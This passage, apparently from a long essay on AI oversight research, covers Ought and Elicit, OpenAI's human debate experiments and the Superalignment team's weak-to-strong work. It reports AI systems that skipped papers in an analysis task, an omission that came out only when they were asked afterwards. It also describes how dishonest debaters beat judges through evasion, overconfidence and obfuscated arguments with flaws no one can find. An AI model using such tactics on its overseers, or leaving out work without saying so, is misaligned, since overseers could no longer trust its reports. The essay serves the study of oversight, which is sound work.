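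One participant in the session doubted that this would be enough, because the small models might themselves be misaligned, and a collection of them might become very effective at pursuing something nobody wanted. Ought answered that hidden scheming is less likely in a small model, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect feedback and search for failures. These points are reasonable for individual models but apply much less to the collection. Ought also admitted that it could not avoid end-to-end training altogether, since much of machine learning's power comes from it.

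Splitting a task can also make the answer worse. Suppose an answer depends on eight steps, each of which is right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils it. If the mistakes are independent, the final answer is right only 66% of the time, and a single model that reads the whole paper and is right 80% of the time would do better. A model that sees only part of a paper may also fail to notice that a key piece of evidence is missing, as judges often did with the film reviews. For example, a paper might call its study double-blind in one paragraph and mention in an appendix that the nurses could tell the pills apart. A model that sees only the first paragraph will confirm that the study was double-blind.

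### The reasons Ought gave in 2022

Ought built a product partly because it would supply tasks that people cared about. In its experiments, Ought had found choosing a task about as hard as choosing a method or implementing it correctly. The options included having people split up reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether this decomposition didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to hold in real use.

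This fits the history of the experiments, which moved from exam questions to music reviews to film reviews without settling anything. But users choose tasks they need done, which are not necessarily good tests of oversight. In the double-blind example, nobody is trying to mislead the reader, and the reader could find the answer by reading the paper.

Ought also chose to build a product because its team liked building things and got faster feedback that way. Its method was based on reasoning steps that people endorse, so it needed people who care about good reasoning, as researchers do. Ought doubted that it would have built a product if it had been researching a different alignment problem. It also argued that alignment research would eventually have to move from theory to practice, and that some groups should start early, "especially in a world with short AI timelines". It hoped that other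 developers would copy Elicit's approach because it worked well, whether or not they cared about safety.

Ought was fairly open about the drawbacks of combining research with a product. An impressive research result may not be useful to customers, and building the features they want most may teach researchers nothing about alignment. Using a bigger model might sometimes be the best way to improve the product. Language models were also barely good enough to replace crowd workers, which limited what Ought could learn from them, and the team worried about splitting up tasks that didn't need it. Ought judged that the combination helped its research on balance, but could easily imagine it being harmful for other teams.

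Ought also expected to have "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit". Earlier that year, a reader asked whether it should care less about commercial success and more about safe systems, and Ought replied that as a nonprofit it had no obligation to succeed commercially. The spin-off removed that protection about a year later.

### Elicit since the spin-off

Byun said in 2024 that becoming a company was "not that eventful", because the team had already been releasing something every week. Elicit had twelve employees at the time, and it had reached $1 million in annual recurring revenue four months after its commercial launch. Some investors had told the founders that researchers have no money and suggested building a legal assistant instead, but the founders kept building for researchers.

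Elicit raised another $22 million in February 2025 to expand beyond academia. Its best market so far has been the health economics teams at pharmaceutical companies, which estimate whether a drug is worth its cost. By April 2026 Elicit had agreements with about 30% of the twenty largest pharmaceutical companies. Academics and other individuals are still its largest group of users, and it now advertises a user base of more than five million researchers.

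In *What's going on in AI?* (2026), part of an April update for investors, Elicit gave 2030 as a rough median date for "AI R&D parity", the point at which leading AI labs would rather lose all their human researchers than all their AI systems. It thought the whole chain of AI production, from chip factories to power plants, might be automated soon after, perhaps in 2032. Elicit did not think society was on track to deal with the resulting risks, including misaligned AI and new biological weapons.

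Elicit responded by working on what it calls hard-to-verify tasks. AI systems improve fastest where a computer can check their answers, as in programming, and more slowly where it can't, as in planning a company's strategy. Elicit tries to make hard-to-verify tasks checkable, partly by splitting them up, checking sources and testing whether the answers are consistent. Because it expected to have little time, it wanted to automate its own operations and approach governments earlier than it normally would.

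Elicit also said that its need for revenue limits its choices. It cannot start with problems that nobody will pay to solve, and companies prefer to buy things with clear, measurable benefits, which hard-to-verify tasks tend to lack. Elicit acknowledged that health economics is in significant part about persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile, and that the field isn't the most central one for managing the arrival of advanced AI.

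The founders' view of process supervision has become more qualified. In a mid-2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Stuhlmüller recalled that when they were "young and naive" they had thought it was better to know that an answer was right for the right reasons. He still thought the justification held up. Two days before the interview, his team had asked several AI systems, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked afterwards how many they had analysed, models reported that they had not done all 100. Stuhlmüller blamed outcome-based training, because someone who saw only the finished report would not have noticed the omission. He called the test anecdotal and gave no failure rates.

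Elicit's remedy is a small programming language in which its research agent writes out a procedure, such as screening a set of papers and extracting data from each. Software then runs that procedure on every paper. Byun's example was that item 9,999 gets the same treatment as item 5. This guarantees that no paper gets skipped, but the model can still misread one.

Byun no longer thinks that people should check long reasoning by following it step by step. In Ought's last years, the team built a tool for viewing the steps of a language-model program and found that retracing them was slow and didn't scale. She now prefers independent checks, such as changing an assumption to see how much the conclusion changes. Stuhlmüller would like AI systems to attach "certificates" to their answers, meaning evidence that would let people check the reasoning without having supervised it. He thinks the choice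 between checking the process and checking the output is still open.

Both approaches are easier if models reason in words. The alternative, sometimes called neuralese, is reasoning in a model's internal numbers, which people cannot read. Stuhlmüller hopes nobody gets neuralese to work well, and is somewhat optimistic because small errors can be corrected when reasoning is in words. A listener still understands a slightly mispronounced word, so the mistake doesn't carry over into the next step. Stuhlmüller compared this to the advantage of digital computers over analog ones, but said he was not an expert on the point.

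### Whether Elicit still advances oversight

Elicit's defenders can point to real continuity with Ought, since the company still splits up tasks so that people can check work they would otherwise have to take on trust. If good citations cut the time needed to check a claim from ten minutes to one, the official with the bridge report could check all 400 claims in under seven hours instead of 67. Ought also learned, by building and using a tool, that retracing a model's steps doesn't scale, which is useful to anyone designing oversight.

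The safety argument from 2022 has weakened, however, because it relied on small models that developers had not trained together towards a single outcome. Elicit now coordinates large commercial models that other companies train mostly on outcomes. By 2024, closed models like these already made up more of its computing costs than open ones. Elicit can constrain what these models do inside a procedure, but it does not control how their developers train them.

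The industry has not adopted Ought's approach to training either. Stuhlmüller believes that the large labs mostly grade final outputs and do little to evaluate the process that produces them, though he stressed that he was speculating. He did see similarities between Elicit's method and a workflows feature that Anthropic had recently launched.

Elicit's published tests also differ from Ought's. They measure, for example, how many relevant papers its search finds and how accurately models extract data. Ought's experiments included an adversary, and a better follow-up could have added the comparison they lacked, with judges who see the whole argument. A company testing a literature-review product has no reason to include either.

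Ought dropped the alignment question from its experiments but not entirely from its aims. Elicit's founders still think about how people can supervise AI, and they build tools that help with ordinary mistakes. But Elicit isn't a scalable oversight program the way Ought was in 2019, when the main purpose of the work was to find out whether an oversight method was sound.

### What decided the change

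Ought was not short of money when it changed course. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists a grant of $1 million over two years from November 2019 and another of $1,593,333, which Open Philanthropy dates to January 2020. Together they make up the $2,593,333 that Open Philanthropy contributed to Ought's $3.8 million funding round. Christiano gave $900,000, and the remaining $290,000 or so came from the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and smaller donors. At Ought's 2019 spending of $1 million a year, the round would have lasted nearly four years.

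That money was for general support, so Ought was free to spend it on a product. But Open Philanthropy described the work it was funding as research on factored cognition, and in 2018 it had said that impressive research progress would matter more for renewal than other measures of success. A product therefore risked displeasing Ought's largest donor. According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had given Ought "over $3.1 million" by July 2022. That matches the total of its three grants up to January 2020, so it had apparently given nothing since, though Ought may not have asked.

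By then Ought had received $5 million from another charitable donor, the Future Fund. The fund's backers ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022, so Ought could expect no more money from it. This may have made venture capital more attractive. The board gave fundraising as a main reason for the spin-off, so the need for money is a strong explanation for what happened in 2023, though a poor one for what happened in 2020.

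The founders disagree a little about how much GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, influenced Ought. Byun had thought GPT-2 a toy and saw GPT-3 as a sign that "now is the time" to build AI tools. Stuhlmüller had always expected such models, and said that no new one had forced Ought to change its plans. Both can be right, since GPT-3 may have affected when Ought built a research assistant but not whether it wanted to build one. Ought had already called itself partly a product organisation in February 2020, and its first forecasting tool barely needed a language model. The literature-review product does need one, because a few searches can require hundreds of paper summaries, far too many for people to write on demand.

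GPT-3 is a weaker explanation for the end of the human experiments. Ought had used people as stand-ins for future AI systems, so it had reason to replace them once good models existed, but two years after GPT-3's release it still considered models barely adequate replacements for crowd workers. People were also better participants for testing whether a judge can catch a skilled deceiver.

The case for the experimental results as a cause is stronger. Ought called its findings brittle in 2022, long after the event, but it had already used that word in January 2020. If the film-review study had shown accuracy rising clearly with depth, Ought would have found it much harder to justify stopping there. Still, the study did not persuade Ought that the method had failed. It was planning deeper trees that January, and in November it still listed factored evaluation among the approaches it would probably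 need. The results seem to have given the team too little reason to continue, rather than a reason to leave.

Both founders had wanted to start a company before they worked at Ought. Stuhlmüller had tried to, but chose a nonprofit because the technology was not ready. Byun had wanted to for several years before she joined in 2019. In 2024 she said that they were both "product people at heart" and that products affect people's lives more directly than papers do. By then they had a product to sell, but the 2018 grant page supports her account, since Ought was already planning to build tools and become more application-driven.

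Ought's statements from 2020 don't suggest that shorter timelines prompted the change. When it announced that February that it had received donations, it praised the donors for thinking decades ahead. Ought included timelines among its reasons in 2022, and by 2026 they had become an argument for expanding Elicit quickly.

Of the four candidate causes, personnel was probably the deciding factor in 2020, because of what the founders wanted to build rather than because anyone left. Inconclusive results made the choice easier, but a better result might only have kept some experiments running alongside the product. Commercial priorities were probably the deciding factor in the 2023 spin-off, and timelines were not decisive in either step.

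## OpenAI's debate research, 2018 to 2022

While Ought was working on music and film reviews, a team at OpenAI was testing debate on physics problems. In December 2020 the team reported a flaw in debate that it could not fix. By the end of January 2021, the three researchers who wrote the original debate proposal had all left the company.

### The 2018 proposal

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in May 2018, while working at OpenAI. In their game, two debaters answer a question and then argue in short turns up to a fixed limit, after which a judge picks a winner. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

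For example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, might be asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't compare the beaches, because each reply only has to defeat the one before it. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii partway through, because she has abandoned her original answer, Alaska.

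Developers would train the debaters by having a model play against itself many times, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaZero. Human judges are too slow to read every debate, so a second model would learn to predict their verdicts and judge most debates. After training, the system could answer without a debate, because training would have rewarded answers that survive one.

The proposal also included a mathematical result. Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A polynomial-time program is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, which is the usual standard for a practical program. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with such a program, $H$, and asked which questions $q$ it could settle with different amounts of help:

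- Alone, $H$ can settle the problems in the class P, which are those it can solve directly.
- With one helper who proposes a solution, $H$ can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.
- With two debaters and a number of turns that can grow polynomially with the length of the question, $H$ can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

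In the last case, Alice's claim is true exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her claim. The proof is short because a textbook theorem turns every PSPACE problem into a formula of this form. One such problem is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice could never find that move, but can count the score after two perfect players have finished.

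The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every PSPACE problem. They also worried about human bias. The assumption of unlimited computation caused the most trouble later.

### Debates about handwritten digits

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels of ink. The debaters could see the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but not fake them.

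| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are the share of games the honest player won, averaged over who moved first. Making the liar name a digit in advance helped the honest player a great deal, because they could then choose pixels that ruled out that digit. The test was fair in one respect, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits on each picture, and the researchers counted the picture as a loss for the honest player if any of them worked.

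The experiment provides little evidence about whether anyone can train good debaters, because Irving and colleagues did not train any. Both players chose their pixels with a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations per move and had full access to the judge. The debaters differed from the judge only in what they could see. The researchers deliberately used greater knowledge as a stand-in for better reasoning, since no system in 2018 could outthink people on most subjects.

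They also built a website where two people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. In informal games they found lying extremely difficult. For example, if Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye and Bob says it is a blade of grass, Alice can ask why there is no green just above or below it. They left formal experiments for later.

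### Physics debates between people

Irving (2019) guessed in an April talk, *Safety at OpenAI*, that debate works only if judges' reasoning is above some threshold. Good enough judges could use debate to align systems far more capable than themselves, but with worse judges it would get nowhere or end in disaster. Irving thought people were close to the threshold, so he wanted to study real judges, and OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists to do it. In a 2026 podcast interview with Reed, he recalled hiring Beth Barnes, who ran the human experiments. She had previously been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist.

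*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019. Like Ought, the team used human experts as stand-ins for powerful AI. They thought it would be a bad sign for AI systems if no debate format could get honest answers out of people.

At first, debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading the debates with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

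The team responded by setting a higher standard, which required judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. This was quicker to measure than a statistical difference from a baseline, but a pass would not have shown how much of the accuracy came from the debate. The team reduced this problem by choosing questions that smart, attentive people often got wrong.

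Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, a collection of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the problem is to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team had also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because its concepts confused the judges. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for than hiding a text or picture from them.

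The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them:

- **Evasion.** In free-text debates, the dishonest side ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. The team introduced rounds in which each debater makes a few short claims and objects to the other's. The next round then covers only one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.
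- **Misleading framing.** A debater could break the problem down in the wrong way and make only true claims within that framing. Under the new rules both sides build a case and attack the other's at the same time, and they can also debate which answer the claims really support.
- **Stalling.** A debater could keep steering towards the same pointless question. The team made debaters pay a little of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can win the payment back by exposing it.
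- **Overconfidence.** If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a debater says 99.99%, that debater looks better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The team therefore scored probabilities instead of counting wins. On a logarithmic scale, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so on average it loses.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there isn't one. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning defended the step under attack, and the honest side struggled to explain the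 trick in 250 characters.

The team's answer was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which step the honest side will attack later, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it defines "the iceberg" as only the ice, the honest side attacks the claim about spilling. If its answers vary, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which is probably larger.

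Developers can't save a copy of a person as they can of a model, so players in the human debates could instead rewind if an answer surprised the other side. They could also bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes ran into the remaining problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction both streams had to travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one stream would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

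On 23 December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments on purpose. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

They gave a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues for two steps:

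- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these steps prove F, so one of them must be wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater doesn't need to know which, and the opponent doesn't know either. By choosing the statements slightly more carefully, the debater can split each step in two again and still leave exactly one false step. Two levels of splitting give four steps, and ten levels give 1,024.

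In the similar dispute over 1,024 invoices in the bridge example, the challenger won after ten halvings because they always knew which half was wrong. Here the honest debater has to guess each time, so the probability of reaching the false step is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Checking twenty steps at random would find it about 2% of the time.

The judge can't simply reject arguments like this, because a true argument can also have 1,024 steps. A dishonest opponent can claim that the true argument has a mistake somewhere and, like an honest opponent facing a false one, be unable to point to it. The judge would have to tell a step that is certainly true from one that is 99.9% likely to be true. The physics debates were smaller but had the same difficulty. One honest argument had about thirty steps with less than half of it written out, and the biggest disagreement over any final step was between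 about 100% and 96%.

A reader suggested that the honest side could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The researchers agreed this was the obvious next thing to try, but worried that an expert might be suspicious only because solving many physics problems had given them a feeling that a certain approach makes them messy. Debate conveys such knowledge poorly because it checks reasoning step by step.

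The result also made the 2018 theorem less encouraging. If the debaters have realistic computational limits, the judge can generally trust only conclusions whose full supporting argument is short enough for a debater to write out. Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that short. They thought iterated amplification, Christiano's other method, had the same weakness.

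The evidence for this was limited. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an April interview for the podcast AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that people could get good at making them, but had not systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. Even so, she thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped. Irving told Reed in 2026 that there was still no good solution, and that the problem could affect any oversight method once systems surpass their human supervisors.

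### The departures

The main events fall within two years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | Irving presents hard-to-find counterarguments as an open problem |
| July to December 2019 | The team runs its first human debates |
| By December 2020 | Irving moves to DeepMind |
| 23 December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano publish the obfuscated-arguments result |
| End of December 2020 | OpenAI announces that Amodei is leaving |
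| End of January 2021 | Christiano leaves |
| By early April 2021 | Barnes is still at OpenAI but no longer works on debate |

Geoffrey Irving led OpenAI's Reflection team, which ran the human debates, and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. He was one of the main researchers on the debates in late 2019, but the acknowledgments in the December 2020 post list him only for feedback, so he probably left between those dates. His reasons for leaving are unclear, but he had not given up on debate. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) asked what had happened to it, and Irving answered, "I'm still doing that stuff."

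Amodei left with a group of colleagues, most of whom went on to Anthropic. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, quotes OpenAI's announcement that their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". This suggests the group disagreed with OpenAI about commercial priorities, though it is only OpenAI's account. Amodei had helped propose debate, but he was not one of the main researchers on the human experiments, so his departure did not remove anyone who was running them.

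Christiano explained why he left OpenAI in a public Q&A on LessWrong in the spring of 2021. He said he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, had long expected to return to it, and thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner if he had not ended up managing the alignment team after Irving's departure. He also said it was not a complete coincidence that he and others had left at about the same time. On 27 April, *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC, the nonprofit he had founded for this theoretical work.

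Barnes later left OpenAI too and started a project at ARC to test whether AI models have dangerous abilities. That project, ARC Evals, became the independent organisation METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

### Whether the result or the departures ended the debates

The human experiments continued after Irving left OpenAI. In August 2020 the team was still looking for outsiders to try to break its debate rules, and by December it had found the flaw that it couldn't fix. Barnes had stopped working on debate by April 2021, while she was still at OpenAI, so her departure didn't end the experiments either.

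In the December post, Barnes and Christiano explained why they were changing direction. They wanted ways to trust what a model has learned from data without having to justify every belief through debate, and they expected theory or machine learning experiments to be more useful for this than experiments on people. They wrote this before Christiano left OpenAI, so it is better evidence of their reasons than a later recollection would be. Both also stopped working on debate, as one would expect if the result had changed their minds.

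Irving had already described the general problem in his April 2019 talk. In his example, Alice says that there are no black swans, since Bob would otherwise have found one. Bob can only reply that he hasn't found one but that they may still exist. Whether his failure counts as evidence depends on how good he is at searching, and the judge may have no way to know that. OpenAI ran the human debates after this talk, so knowing about the problem in principle did not put the team off. In 2020 the team learned that people could create the problem almost at will, in ordinary language.

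Irving also drew a different conclusion from the same result. He told Filan in 2022 that most of the major uncertainties about debate remained, and that he was building towards full debates between language models. He later worked on protocols meant to handle obfuscated arguments. If he had stayed at OpenAI, he would probably have pursued debate there.

The result therefore seems to have ended the human experiments, while the departures explain why OpenAI did not soon resume debate research with language models. Christiano's turn to theory fits both explanations, because the result gave him a theoretical problem to work on, but he had also planned such a move for years. Jan Leike came from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead OpenAI's alignment team. He wanted to continue oversight research, but through recursive reward modelling, a related method he had developed in which AI systems help people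 evaluate other AI systems.

### Book summaries and written critiques

OpenAI's next large oversight experiment was on summarising novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. Ouyang had worked on the 2019 debates, and Leike and Christiano also co-wrote the paper.

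A novel often has more than 100,000 words, so checking a summary against the book takes many hours. The human raters instead compared each summary with the shorter texts it was based on. Other people who had read the whole books then scored the final summaries from 1 to 7. 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, which is about the average for summaries written by people, and another 15% scored a 5.

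This was factored cognition with a language model doing most of the tasks, and it had a weakness Ought had already found. A rater who sees only one step can't tell whether a lower-level summary left out something important. The experiment also had no dishonest debater trying to exploit that weakness.

Irving told Filan that his group at OpenAI had chosen summarisation because they expected the text to contain everything needed to judge a summary. But he had since found that a good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, or convert a sum of money into another currency, and a judge needs outside information to check either.

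William Saunders, who had worked at Ought and had built the website for the later physics debates, was the lead author of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). He and his colleagues trained language models to critique answers to questions about a text. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The critiques also helped when a person had deliberately written a misleading answer, so this work was closer to the debate experiments than the book summaries were.

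A critique is in effect the first reply in a debate. Irving said in 2022 that he thought of debate, in the most general sense, as models critiquing themselves, and by that definition OpenAI had returned to debate. But the person checking the answer saw no defence of it, so the experiment couldn't show whether a dishonest model would persuade that person to dismiss a fair criticism.

Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones with its ability to explain what was wrong. Even large models seemed to detect flaws that they did not describe. Similarly, an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may recognize that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge a mistake.

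OpenAI also took a renewed interest in theory. In 2022 Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas to study what complexity theory could contribute to alignment. He would work with Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Christiano had left the company eighteen months earlier to do similar work.

### What decided the outcome

The human debates probably stopped mainly because the team's experiments revealed a problem that new rules could not fix. A staff departure probably decided the fate of OpenAI's debate research as a whole, since the person most committed to it had moved to DeepMind and continued it there.

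Commercial priorities had some influence. In October 2020, before the obfuscated-arguments post, Christiano's team was advertising for people to help align GPT-3, which OpenAI had begun to sell that summer. But GPT-3 also let researchers test oversight on a capable language model, so the team was not simply moving away from research. Barnes and Christiano did not give timelines as a reason for changing direction. OpenAI's wider oversight program continued after the result and the departures, with a new leader and different methods.

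## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and pledged a large amount of computing power to the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, within days of both team leaders leaving.

### The launch and the 20% pledge

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's alignment research since 2021. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave them the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A solution had to include evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI hoped that the team's findings would at least help people plan if the effort fell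 short.

The team planned to automate most alignment work by first building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. It would then use vast amounts of compute to have this system align more capable successors. People would have to trust the first system, so the team needed a way to train it on tasks people couldn't judge and a way to search the trained model for bad behaviour. The researchers would test the search by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether it detected them. Scalable oversight was part of the training step, alongside research on how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't.

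Burns and colleagues later listed some of the plan's assumptions. One was that a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, has no long-term goals and isn't deceiving anyone. Another was that moderately superhuman systems would have enough time to finish the alignment work before much stronger ones arrived. The researchers did not think these were necessarily valid, and wanted to test them or find ways to make them true.

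OpenAI formed the team mainly because of its beliefs about timelines. It wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade", and a mid-2027 deadline would leave a little time to spare. Short timelines also made automating alignment research attractive, because human researchers working alone might not finish in time. The research was less new than the announcement made it sound. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), training AI to do alignment research was already one of three parts of OpenAI's approach, and Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. Because OpenAI thought timelines might be short, it gave this existing work a deadline, a founder's attention and a claim on the company's chips.

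OpenAI worded its compute pledge in two ways in the announcement. At the top, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the figure, added "over the next four years", and pledged the compute to the general problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on. Under the second wording, alignment work by other teams could count towards the 20%.

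The pledge covered only compute secured "to date", which limited it a good deal. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had secured 100,000 chip-years of computing by July 2023, a fifth would be 20,000, or 5,000 a year for four years. If OpenAI then used 200,000 chip-years in the fourth year, 5,000 would be only 2.5% of that year's compute, while a fifth would be 40,000. Few readers made this distinction at the time. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a growing supply. Leike remarked that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

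### Training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels

The team's best-known experiment came out in December 2023, when Burns and colleagues published their work on weak-to-strong generalization. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had needed about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest. Small models labelled the training examples for larger ones on three kinds of task:

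- 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to questions with two possible answers.
- Chess puzzles, in which the model had to give the best first move.
- Reward modelling for ChatGPT, in which the model predicted which reply a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train a chatbot.

They scored each student by the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that it closed.

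| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Best improvement tried |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest teacher | Auxiliary confidence loss, which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and above 40% for some pairs close in size | Training through intermediate models, which helped most with large students |
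| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations themselves, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap scores only 63%, while one that recovers 80% scores 84%.

The auxiliary confidence loss produced the largest gain. Plain training penalizes the student when its answer differs from the teacher's label. The auxiliary loss adds a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the teacher disagrees. For example, a small teacher model might label a sarcastic film review as positive when GPT-4, the student, rates it as probably negative. Plain training would move GPT-4 towards the teacher's mistake, and the extra term counteracts this. The auxiliary loss improved results on most of the language benchmarks, but slightly hurt smaller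 students that were not much more capable than their teachers.

In chess, the share of the performance gap recovered shrank as the student model got larger, which would be a bad sign if it also held for oversight in general. The researchers partly avoided this by having the teacher train a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This method helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling.

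Reward modelling gave the worst results, although it is the closest of the three to how OpenAI trains its products. The researchers could recover about 30% to 40% of the gap by combining the extra training with stopping at the best point, before the student had learned too many of its teacher's mistakes. But they chose that point by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman model.

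Ought's film-review study was weaker because its researchers chose their settings after seeing the data. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they guarded against the same problem by keeping GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks out of this process until the end. The large gain from the confidence loss is therefore unlikely to come only from tuning.

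The Superalignment team called its results "highly encouraging" but described its methods as proofs of concept, because none worked consistently across the three kinds of task. It also concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, which supported the case for having such a team.

### Mistakes that a student can copy

The student model's success on language benchmarks depended on its not copying its teacher too closely. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones, even though all of them trained on those errors. Future models may copy human errors more readily than these students copied their teachers'.

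To see how much this mattered, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the teacher's answer to every question and asking what the student thought. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

The kind of mistake matters too. Two teachers can each be wrong on one question in five but affect a student differently. If the first makes mistakes at random, a student with enough data can treat them as noise and learn the right rule. If the second is always wrong about the longest questions, the student can learn that error as if it were part of the task. Burns and colleagues tested both patterns, among others, and found that results varied greatly between teachers with the same accuracy. People judging work beyond their abilities probably make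 many mistakes of the second type. The official with the bridge report, for instance, might trust every claim that comes with a precise number.

The researchers had a better answer to their other main worry, that the models had already seen people solve similar tasks during pretraining. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for newer models that had learned from images without labels. The newer models still recovered about half the gap, so at least for images, the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen human answers.

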